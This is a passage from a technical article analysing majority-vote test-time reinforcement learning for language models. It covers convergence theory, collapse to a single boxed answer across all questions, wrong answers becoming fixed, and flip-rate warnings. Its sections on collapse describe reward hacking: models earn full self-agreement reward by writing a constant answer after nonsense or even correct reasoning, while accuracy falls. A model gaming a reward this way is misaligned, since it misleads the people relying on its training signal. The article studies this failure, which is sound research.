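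The error also gets harder to undo. Suppose someone supplied the true answer, and each later update multiplied the odds of 108 by 1.65 instead. At the start, one such update would put 108 ahead of 96. After five updates in the wrong direction, it would take six.

GRPO adds to the problem because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all rollouts agree. If 31 of the 32 rollouts in a training batch end on 96 and one ends on 108, the correct answer, that rollout gets an advantage of about −5.6 and each wrong one gets about +0.18. If all 32 end on 96, the update does nothing, so it can't bring back the correct answer the model has stopped producing.

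In practice, TTRL takes a single gradient step per round of voting instead of solving for the best policy, so He and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit on how far the policy can move in one round. The example uses a multiplier of 1.65 to make the steps visible. With β = 0.1, the multiplier would be about 22,000, and solving fully for the best policy would take the answer 96 from 40% to above 99.9% in one round.

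They measured the actual speed by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote so that chance had little influence on the winner. The majority answer started with between 7% and 15% of the rollouts and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. On one problem its share went from 39% at step 10 to 91% at step 20, close to the range in the table but over twice as many steps. Over the whole run on that problem, the odds grew by an average factor of about 1.18 per step. The growth was much faster between steps 15 and 20 than before or after, so the constant multiplier is a simplification.

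### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues turned the repeated update into a theorem about the majority-vote loop, with one training step per vote. Under two assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1:

- **Majority stability:** every vote has the same winner as the first vote.
- **Effective learning:** every training step raises the probability of the majority answer.

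If a₀ is the winner of the first vote, the policy approaches

$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y':\,\text{ans}(y')=a_0}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} & \text{if } \text{ans}(y)=a_0\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ans(y) is the final answer of rollout y, and π_ref is the original model. In the limit, the model always answers a₀, but its reasoning can still vary, because the rollouts that end on a₀ keep the same proportions to each other as before training. If half of the original rollouts that ended on 96 left out the appetizer and the other half made some other mistake, that split would remain.

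The proof concerns the gap between the majority answer's probability and 1. If every update reached the best policy, each one would eventually multiply this gap by about e^(−1/β), or 0.61 for β = 2. In the restaurant example, the gap shrinks more slowly at first, from 60% to 48%, and approaches this rate only once the answer 96 dominates. Updates usually go only part of the way to the best policy, and the rate then depends on how far each one goes.

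The second assumption must be slightly stronger than the theorem states. A probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 70%, if the increases shrink too quickly. In the proof, He and colleagues therefore require each step to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's best policy. The four problems they measured behaved that way.

Zhang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without the penalty term. Under their model-collapse proposition, training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model is reward hacking, meaning it earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

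Their proof assumes tiny, noise-free training steps and a tabular policy, a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer to a question. The average push on an unrewarded answer is then proportional to how often the model gives it. So 108, at 30%, would fall faster than a rare wrong total at 1%, whereas He and colleagues' formula lowers all unrewarded answers by the same factor. In a tabular model trained by plain policy gradient, the strongest competitor therefore falls fastest, and when the favourite is wrong, that competitor may well be the right answer.

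Both results predict the end state from the model's initial preferences. He et al. call the process sharpening because it strengthens a preference the model already has, and they extend the analysis to rewards for confidence.

### If an early vote goes the other way

The assumption that the majority never changes is the weaker of the two. He et al. argue that with enough rollouts, the winner of the vote is almost certainly the model's most probable answer. Training then raises that answer's probability, so it remains the most probable. In their experiment with 1,024 rollouts, the winner did not change in 200 rounds. But TTRL normally uses 64 votes, and the leading answers may be nearly tied early in a run.

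In the restaurant example, 108 wins the first vote of 64 about 15% of the time. One idealised update would then lower 96 from 40% to 33% and raise 108 from 30% to 41%. At that point 108 would win the next vote about three times in four, and a second win would raise it to 54%. Across all possible sequences of votes, with a multiplier of 1.65, about one run in seven ends with the model nearly certain of 108, the right answer, and the other six end with it nearly certain of 96.

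After an early flip, the theorem therefore no longer predicts which answer will win, although the model is still likely to become certain of one of them. Once any answer has a large lead, further flips are very unlikely. After a single idealised update in favour of 96, the chance that 108 wins the next vote drops from 15% to well under 1%.

Flips can also do harm. If the model had started with 108 at 40% and 96 at 30%, 96 would win about 15% of first votes, and the update would make it the favourite. A sampling accident can thus become a real preference for the wrong answer, which later votes, however large, will confirm. In this way, training can turn the second of Wang and colleagues' errors into the first. Extra votes early in a run protect right and wrong favourites alike from flips. With 256 votes, 96 would win the first vote in the original example about 97% of the time, which removes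 most of the lucky flips to the right answer.

He and colleagues observed one similar loss in their experiment on 25 single problems, which rewarded confidence instead of agreement. The model's most probable answer to that problem was right at first, but the highest-scoring rollout alternated between right and wrong, and the model drifted to a wrong answer. On 22 of the other problems, training only strengthened the model's initial answer.

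### What other questions change

The theorem covers one question at a time, but a real adaptation run trains the same weights on many questions. In several of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, TTRL beat the model's original majority vote, which would be impossible if the theorem fully described such runs. Training must therefore have overturned some wrong majorities.

Wang and colleagues measured such changes on MATH-500 by checking how many of the problems that each model's original majority vote got right were still solved as majority-vote training went on. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept about 90% of them, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct kept nearly all. Both also solved some problems that their original votes had got wrong. The results on most problems therefore matched the theorem's prediction, while a minority changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When most of the original majority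 answers are wrong, sharpening mainly makes the model more confident in wrong answers. In a run on AIME 2025, the vote share approached 1 while label accuracy stayed close to zero.

Training on one question can also make a model worse at others. To check that training can reach the policy in their formula, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the majority-vote rewards, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy fell to zero on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which the model was training on. Sharpening alone would not cause this, because a model that only became more likely to give its original most common answer to each question would still be right wherever that answer was correct.

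## Collapse to one answer for every question

One would expect a model that gives the same final answer to every question to have zero accuracy on three benchmarks at once. If p(a | x) is the probability that the model's final answer to question x is a, then collapse to one answer means that p(a | x) is close to 1 for the same a on every question.

Collapse differs from becoming certain of a wrong answer to one question. Suppose a model gets the restaurant bill and a second problem, which asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight). A model that has become certain of a wrong total writes 96 for the bill but may still write 8 for the squares, while a collapsed model writes 1 for both. The vote share approaches 100% in either case, so it can't distinguish them. Counting how many different answers win the vote across a set of questions can, and it needs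 no answer key.

### The cheapest way to agree

The majority-vote reward compares each rollout only with other rollouts for the same question. With many rollouts, the average reward on a question approaches the share of its most common answer, so training pushes up

$$J=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_a\, p(a\mid x)\Big]$$

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model is certain of one answer to each question, whether or not those answers are correct. For 30 questions with answers from 0 to 999, all 1,000³⁰ ways of assigning an answer to every question earn the full reward. Only one of them is the correct answer key, and 1,000 of them give the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* states that giving an identical response to every input is an optimal policy for this reward, and that long training should be expected to find this policy if that is easier than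 solving the problems.

Policies that give every question the same answer are a tiny fraction of those with a perfect score, so it matters that they are easy to learn. A model that always answers 1 needs only a strong tendency to write 1 in the box from which the program extracts the final answer, while a model that gives each question its own answer has to work something out from each question. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes this as a formatting hack, in which a model earns full agreement by repeatedly putting a frequent symbol in the answer box.

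### What shared weights add

The earlier calculation for the restaurant bill left out the weights that all questions share. Without shared weights, the model would rarely collapse to one answer for every question. It would settle on whichever answer it initially gave most often to each question, so it would end up answering 1 only where 1 was already its most common answer.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how shared weights lead to collapse. Some parameters shift all answers in the same way, for example by favouring a format or a particular value. Such a parameter receives the majority-vote signal from every problem, while a parameter that matters for only one problem receives the signal from that problem alone.

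A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the score of answer a on question x is the sum of two numbers, one specific to the question and one shared by all questions, and that the probabilities follow from the scores in the usual way:

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,s_{x,a}+b_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\,s_{x,a'}+b_{a'}}}$$

Training raises the probability of the majority answer m. The push on the score of m is p_m(1 − p_m), and the push on the score of any other answer a is −p_m p_a. Let the majority answer have 40% of the probability on every question. Let 1 be the majority answer on 5% of the questions and have a probability of 2% on the rest. One pass through N questions then pushes the shared score of 1 by

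$$N\,(0.05\times 0.24-0.95\times 0.008)=0.0044\,N$$

In the same pass, the favourite on each question gets a push of 0.24 on its own score. The shared score for the answer 1 gets about half that push with 30 questions (0.13) and about 18 times that push with 1,000 (4.4). Its push also grows as 1 wins more votes, so collapse in such a model starts slowly and finishes fast. If 1 led on 20% of the questions and nothing else had changed, the push would be more than nine times as large.

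*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports a direct test of this idea, although no single number in a language model acts as the shared score. Changing the output layer to remove its shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding the direction back caused it. Collapse also grew with the size of the training set and the entropy of the original model.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a theoretical analysis of GRPO with majority voting. It finds that feedback on answers, combined with shared parameters, "inevitably" drives the model to give one answer regardless of the input. "Inevitably" is too strong for real runs, since those on a few dozen questions usually avoid collapse. The paper also proves that collapse disappears if the update skips the tokens of the final answer, even though the reward stays the same. This suggests that collapse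 comes from training the model directly on which answer to write.

The distinction between shared and separate errors also helps explain why majority-vote training often starts well. Errors that differ from question to question push the weights in different directions and partly cancel out over a batch, while an error that many questions share adds up. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) therefore examines whether the error between two sources of reward has a shared component. It also describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

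### A run on 17,398 problems

The best-documented collapse is reported in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a training site for mathematics competitions. Each step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which the model trained on, and compared the run with one whose rewards were based on the true answers.

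At first the two runs improved at about the same rate. The majority-vote run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with true answers. Its accuracy then fell sharply, while the other run kept improving slowly. As accuracy began to fall, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped, so the reward alone would have suggested that the run was improving. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model jumped at the same time. Training included a penalty for that divergence, but its weight was only 0.001 and it did not prevent the jump.

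The timing is evidence that shared weights caused the collapse. At 16 problems per step, one pass through the set takes about 1,090 steps. The peak came when the model had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 problems, or 37% to 55% of the set. If each problem comes up once per pass, no question had yet had a second vote. In the restaurant-bill calculation, a wrong answer dominates only after repeated votes on the same question. Here the model's answers came to agree on questions it had not trained on before, so it must have learned something that applied to all of them.

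After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question, with a few unrelated words or symbols around it. For the problem about perfect squares, the original model had begun a sensible solution by listing the squares below 2023 and checking which were divisible by 5. The trained model wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. For another problem, it wrote "drained", a boxed 1 and fragments of text. For a third, it wrote only a string of punctuation before the 1.

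The text before the box may turn into nonsense because it no longer affects the reward once the box always contains a 1. The researchers describe this text as essentially random tokens with very high entropy. Uncertainty averaged over the whole response would therefore be very high, even though the model was almost certain of its final answer.

Easier training sets delayed the collapse. On MATH (12,000 problems), it appeared only after more than two passes. On 919 older AIME problems, the model did at least as well as with true answers for all ten passes. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on AIME. Training on MATH with majority voting can work well for other models too. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for its own method of preventing collapse, and the baseline raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 27.8%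 to 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 87.3% for training on true answers.

The researchers suspected that hard problems make it easier for a model to abandon what it knows than to learn the task. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, which is about as many steps as one pass through the whole set. The model did not collapse. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, so most rollouts already agreed and the updates had little left to change. The researchers caution that more training might still cause a collapse. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the easy subset had only a third as many questions.

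### Correct reasoning with the wrong final answer

A collapsed model does not always write nonsense. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models with majority-vote rewards on 1,024 questions, using 16 rollouts per vote. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes two of the model's rollouts from step 846.

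One question was how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose at 342 grams per mole, or 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other question was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed, with proportionality constant k. The model correctly derived τ₀/k but again gave 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because all the other rollouts for the same question had also ended on 0.

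These rollouts show that a model can collapse without losing the ability to solve the problem. An evaluation of final answers would miss this ability because the correct result appears only in the reasoning. The rollouts are also consistent with collapse beginning in the answer tokens. Reasoning about sucrose has little in common with reasoning about a wheel, but both responses end with a boxed answer, so an update that favours 0 in the box on one question carries over easily to the other. Two rollouts can't establish how common this pattern is. It could be an early stage of the collapse into nonsense, but the two were observed in different models trained on different data.

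Rahman and colleagues found that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematics, held up under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Majority voting did improve a version of the Llama model that they had further trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with verified answers. A model's earlier training therefore affects whether the same reward helps or harms it.

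### Rise and fall across rewards and settings

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO, using five rewards that don't require known correct answers. One was majority voting, and the other four rewarded confidence, measured from the model's token probabilities. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples per weight update, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the number of rollouts per question.

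With majority voting, the model at first matched or slightly exceeded training on true answers. Then the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. The settings mostly changed how soon this happened:

| Setting varied | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Lower values (0.6 and 0.8) became unstable early. A higher value (1.2) lasted longer but peaked lower than 1.0. |
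| Samples per weight update | The smallest size collapsed within 20 steps, and the largest was the most stable. |
| Penalty for moving away | It delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. |
| Rollouts per question | With 32 rollouts the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With 8 or fewer it lasted the whole pass. |

The result for rollouts is surprising because more votes make the label more reliable. He et al. suggest that more votes also strengthen the majority signal. Another possible reason is that a unanimous group produces no update in GRPO. If the leading answer has 90% of the probability, a group of 8 is unanimous 43% of the time and a group of 32 only 3% of the time, so larger groups keep moving the model toward that answer for longer.

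They conclude that nearly all settings eventually degrade, and that even the most stable collapse at around 1,000 steps. The main exception is self-certainty, a confidence reward that favours token probabilities far from uniform. It was largely insensitive to the number of rollouts and the number of samples per update, but the model hardly improved in those runs. The confidence rewards also fail in other ways, by producing very short or repetitive responses, for example, so a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model has settled on one answer.

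The evidence that collapse is inevitable is weaker for majority voting with few rollouts, because runs with 8 or fewer were still stable when the pass ended. But a pass lasted only about 270 steps, and in a separate measurement with 8 rollouts and otherwise default settings, the same model collapsed at step 280.

### Model Collapse Step

The Model Collapse Step, as He and colleagues call this measurement, is the training step at which reward accuracy under majority voting drops below 1%. Reward accuracy can't be lower than label accuracy, so below 1% the majority answer must be wrong on more than 99% of the questions. This threshold separates collapse from ordinary sharpening, because sharpening alone would take a model below 1% only if nearly all the answers it gave most often at the start were wrong.

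They measured the step for seven models and compared it with how much each model gained on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers:

| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain with true answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
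| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

The models that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers, so He and colleagues propose the measure as a way to choose a model for reinforcement learning with less compute. With settings that speed up collapse, testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, while the full training runs took 5.6 times as many, and the models ranked in roughly the same order. They attribute the link to how well a model's confidence matches correctness before training. A model whose preferred answers are mostly right can reinforce them for longer before its errors take over.

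The ranking covers only seven models, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Four of the seven models gained four points or less, which is about one problem, so the ranking depends heavily on the three strongest models, all from the Qwen family. Some of the results also conflict with other experiments. In the table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed before the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Rahman and colleagues' work the math model was the one that held up. The larger Qwen models in the table lasted longer than the smaller ones of the same generation, but in another of He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

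He and colleagues also state that the measure needs no true labels, but their own definition requires them, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the true answer would have given. Although the training itself uses no true answers, they are needed to find the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Someone with a labelled set of problems can still use the measure to compare models before a long run, but it can't be calculated in test-time training, where the answers are unknown.

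A version without labels might use the step at which one answer starts to win the vote on nearly every question. A sudden rise in the majority-vote reward would be less reliable, because that reward also approaches 1 in small runs that keep their accuracy. Either signal would need its own comparison with the gains from true answers, because the table's ranking comes from the version that uses labels.

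## Wrong answers that become fixed on single questions

Most of the collapses above happened in runs on hundreds or thousands of questions. Test-time runs often cover far fewer, sometimes only the 30 problems of one AIME, and some researchers conclude that this makes them safe. Others have tracked individual questions through test-time runs and found many that the model answered correctly at the start and wrongly at the end. They worry about lock-in, where a wrong answer to one question gains so large a share of the votes that further training only strengthens it.

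### Why small sets look safe

To test the effect of set size, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run took 600 steps of 32 problems each, so each problem appeared 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, but in the runs on 512 or more, reward accuracy collapsed while the model's agreement with itself kept rising. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds each, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

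On 32 problems, the majority-vote reward soon approached 1 while the share of correct responses stayed high. He et al. suggest that a small set causes only local overfitting, where the model memorises its answers to those problems and otherwise changes little. To support this, they report a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a collapsed model will have moved further from its starting point whatever caused the collapse.

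They then ran the same model on 40 AMC problems, training and testing it on the same questions as a test-time user would. Accuracy rose and levelled off, and the AIME 2024 score also improved. In a run on DAPO with the same number of problems per step, accuracy rose and then fell.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes a similar contrast. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up answering 1 to everything after training on DAPO, but it did not collapse when trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy and reward both levelled off early. By the end, the model gave a single answer to nearly every problem, and since accuracy stayed high, that answer must have varied from problem to problem. The gain over taking a vote with the original model was modest, and it was larger on larger test sets.

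The researchers conjecture that the run stayed stable because it used only 30 problems. The model quickly settles on a majority answer to each by reinforcing the reasoning that leads to it, and once all rollouts agree, the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the rollouts disagree, so the pressure towards agreement continues until the model learns the shortcut of giving the same answer to every problem. If this is right, the updates also stop when the majority answer is wrong, and that answer becomes fixed.

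The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one small model and one difficult dataset, so it isn't a general limit. Zuo and colleagues' models improved on MATH-500 over ten passes, even though it is almost as large as the set on which every run collapsed. In Wang and colleagues' rerun of TTRL, two of the three runs that collapsed were on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

### A stable run with every answer wrong

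He and colleagues also tested an extreme case. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem from the original model and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. They then trained the model on these problems, using votes among eight responses to set the rewards.

At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 labels happened to be right. After 100 steps, none were, and agreement among the model's answers kept increasing. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC, which were not in the training set, improved slightly. The AIME score stayed at roughly 4% to 6% throughout, so the gain on AIME was less than one problem.

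He and colleagues take this as evidence that training on a small set is safe, because the model did not collapse to one answer and improved slightly on other benchmarks. But in test-time training, the training problems are the ones people want answered, and here the model ended up locked into a wrong answer on all 32. An average over other benchmarks can detect collapse but not this lock-in.

In their experiment on 25 single problems, which rewarded confident responses instead of agreement, training rarely changed whether an answer was right. When the model always chose the most probable next token, its answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only grew more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong.

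The outcome depended mainly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was right. On the two corrected problems it usually was, even though the model's most probable answer was wrong at first. Voting can have a similar effect when the right answer is the most common across many differently worded responses but the single most probable response is wrong. Training can then correct the answer the model gives without sampling, but it does so by reinforcing the answer that was already most common.

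### What happened to each question

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed every question through TTRL runs with three models on four benchmarks. For each question, they measured the share of responses that matched the true answer. They call this label accuracy, although other papers use that term for how often the pseudo-label is right. They averaged it over the first three checkpoints of the run and over the last five, then sorted the questions into six groups:

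| Group | Share correct at the start | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | 70% or more | 60% or more |
| Degraded | 50% or more | More than 20 points lower |
| Learned | Below 15% | 50% or more |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | Higher, or at most 15 points lower |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

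On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.2% were learned, or 269 questions against one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%, or four questions against two. Qwen3-4B was already reliably right on 74.4% of the questions at the start, so its votes mostly reinforced correct answers. The results for the other two models on MATH-500 and AMC were:

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Marginal degraded | Learned | Stable always right | Always wrong |
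|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 12.0% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 13.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 63.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 48.2% | 47.0% |

Lin and colleagues define "degraded" questions more broadly than their description of them as going from correct to incorrect. A question that falls from 95% to 70% counts as degraded, although the right answer still wins every vote. It also counts as "stable always right", and they don't explain which group takes precedence. Their definition of "learned" is much narrower. A question that rises from 40% to 100% counts as "marginal stable" because it started above 15%. Comparing degraded with learned questions therefore compares any large fall with only the most extreme rises, which exaggerates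 how far the harm exceeds the benefit.

The definitions also show how pass@1 can rise while many questions get worse. Take a benchmark of three questions:

| Question | Before | After | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | Marginal stable |
| B | 90% | 55% | Degraded |
| C | 90% | 55% | Degraded |
| Average (pass@1) | 67% | 70% | |

Pass@1 rose by three points, even though two questions degraded and none counted as learned. Sharpening produces many gains like the one on question A, where the right answer was the most common from the start but had only a small share of the votes.

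However, this explanation doesn't work for the most striking result. Lin and colleagues report that Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but also that its scores fell by an average of 63 points on degraded questions and 31 on marginal degraded ones. Those falls alone would lower the average over all 500 questions by about 36 points, and the other groups barely changed or were tiny. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints, such as the best one for pass@1 and the last ones for the groups. They may also use different measures, because the appendix describes the accuracy of the pseudo-label while the main text describes the share of correct responses.

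Lock-in on a wrong answer that was the most common at the start can't explain most of these 269 questions either. A degraded question starts with the right answer in at least half of the responses, so that answer usually wins the vote, and each update should make it more likely. Something must have moved the model away from the right answers on many questions at once. Collapse to one answer across questions would do that, and the run had the conditions for it. MATH-500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues' runs collapsed, and Lin and colleagues trained on it for 30 passes, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues. The number of different answers that won the vote across the benchmark would show whether the run collapsed, but Lin and colleagues don't define that measure.

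In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the same model still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its original vote had got right. They trained on eight responses per question, while Lin and colleagues used 32, and He and colleagues found that larger groups bring collapse sooner. The 53.8% figure therefore probably reflects one configuration that went badly wrong and isn't typical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 13.8% is better evidence that a run can damage a model's answers to individual questions while leaving most of the benchmark intact.

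### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues also found that, on questions that end up wrong, the right answer still wins some of the votes early in training but almost none later. They call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer won about 58% of the votes on degraded and always-wrong questions at the start, and almost none in the last third of the run. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems.

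To detect the window without an answer key, they use the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer to a question changes from one step to the next. For question i at step t, over the last W steps, it is

$$\text{FR}_i^t=\frac1W\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf 1\big[\hat a_i^{\,s}\neq \hat a_i^{\,s-1}\big]$$

where âᵢˢ is the majority answer at step s, and W was 5 in their experiments. Suppose the winners for the restaurant bill over six steps are 96, 108, 96, 96, 108 and 108. The winner changes three times in five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. If 96 wins the next six votes, the flip rate falls to zero.

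In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate rose early and then dropped, and pass@1 fell only after that drop. On MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of Llama's responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it dropped. They therefore treat the flip rate as an early warning, and built a fix called TTRL-Guard around it.

A falling flip rate shows that a question is settling on an answer, but not whether that answer is right. It also falls when 108 permanently beats 96. If a wrong answer has a large lead from the first vote, the majority answer rarely changes, so the flip rate gives no warning. Most of the 32 problems in He and colleagues' extreme case were probably like this, since their wrong answers started with more than 40% of the responses. The window can help only on questions where the right answer still has a competitive share of the votes.

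### A race between two answers

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines how early the outcome becomes fixed, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of each of the ten options. They counted a question as decided when one letter reached 95%. In the sets where they continued training for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

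Hwang and colleagues also derived the odds that early luck reverses a small lead. Let g be the natural logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's. For 96 at 40% and 108 at 30%, g is ln(4/3), or 0.29. If each answer had its own adjustable score, then for small training steps

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the two answers are tied, each has an even chance of winning. Quadrupling the step size has the same effect as halving the leader's advantage, because larger steps increase the influence of early luck. In one simulated example with two leading answers close together and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

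This formula did not fit real networks well. A network's answers share weights, so an update that lowers the eight trailing options also moves the two leaders, and it may pull one down more than the other. Hwang and colleagues replace g with g + B to account for this, where B is the total shift. They calculate B before training by measuring how strongly the model's weights connect the options. Smaller steps shrink the random part of the race but not B, so B can then make the runner-up win almost regardless of chance.

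Simulations of the training on each question, run in advance, predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. This supports the claim that the model's state before the first update determines much of the outcome on each question. But the experiments left out written reasoning, clipping and any penalty for moving away from the original model, so free-form mathematics problems may behave differently.

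Training on other questions at the same time also affects which answer wins. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the answer that was most common at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. They chose the questions to cover a range of gaps between the top two answers, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the majority answer changes on an ordinary benchmark.

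### How much a question's own label matters

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* makes the strongest case that the other questions in a batch affect a model's answer to a question more than that question's own vote does. By its calculation, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient (its contribution to the weight update) accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions account for the rest. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

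They also tested the model on difficult MATH-500 problems outside the training set. Its original majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling the same model would have changed. Training on other questions whose votes are mostly informative can therefore correct a wrong majority.

Those runs drew 256 problems per step from a pool of about 29,000, so 20 steps used at most 5,120 of them, with little need to repeat any. Test-time runs repeat the same questions many times, 80 times in Zuo and colleagues' AIME runs. The researchers themselves expect majority voting to do worse when a model revisits the same questions until errors accumulate. Small batches probably also give each question's label more weight. Lin and colleagues used batches of eight, and He and colleagues' single-problem runs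 had no other questions that could correct an error.

He and colleagues' set-size experiments and the AIME run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B support the claim that small sets rarely cause the model to give one answer to everything. They don't support the stronger claim that individual questions in those sets are safe from becoming fixed on wrong answers. It remains unclear how many questions an ordinary test-time run turns from right to wrong, and whether this happens because of the votes on the question itself or because of training on the other questions. To find out, researchers would need to follow each question through repeated runs on small sets and compare these with runs trained on the true answers. They would also need to sample the original model twice to see how many majority answers change by chance. Lin and colleagues compare TTRL only with other methods that use no answer key.

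### The lost warning

Before training, disagreement among rollouts is a useful sign that the model is uncertain. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) explains that votes on difficult questions tend to spread out because correct responses are rare and wrong ones differ from each other. Its method gives positive rewards only when the responses clearly concentrate on one answer. Difficult questions are also where the most common answer is most often wrong, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

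Standard GRPO gives the largest advantages to responses that match the least certain labels. If a share f of the responses gets the reward, each has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f) after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This advantage is 3 when the winning answer has 10% of the responses and 0.33 when it has 90%. So when responses are scattered and an answer wins by a narrow margin, GRPO strongly reinforces each response that gave it.

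As training goes on, the vote shares stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In He and colleagues' runs, agreement rose towards 1 both on an ordinary set of 32 problems and on the set where every final label was wrong. Suppose a run on 30 problems ends with 12 right answers and 18 wrong ones, all with nearly 100% of the votes. A user who reads the vote share as confidence would expect nearly all 30 answers to be correct. Rescaling the shares can't help, because the right and wrong answers have the same share.

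Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap:

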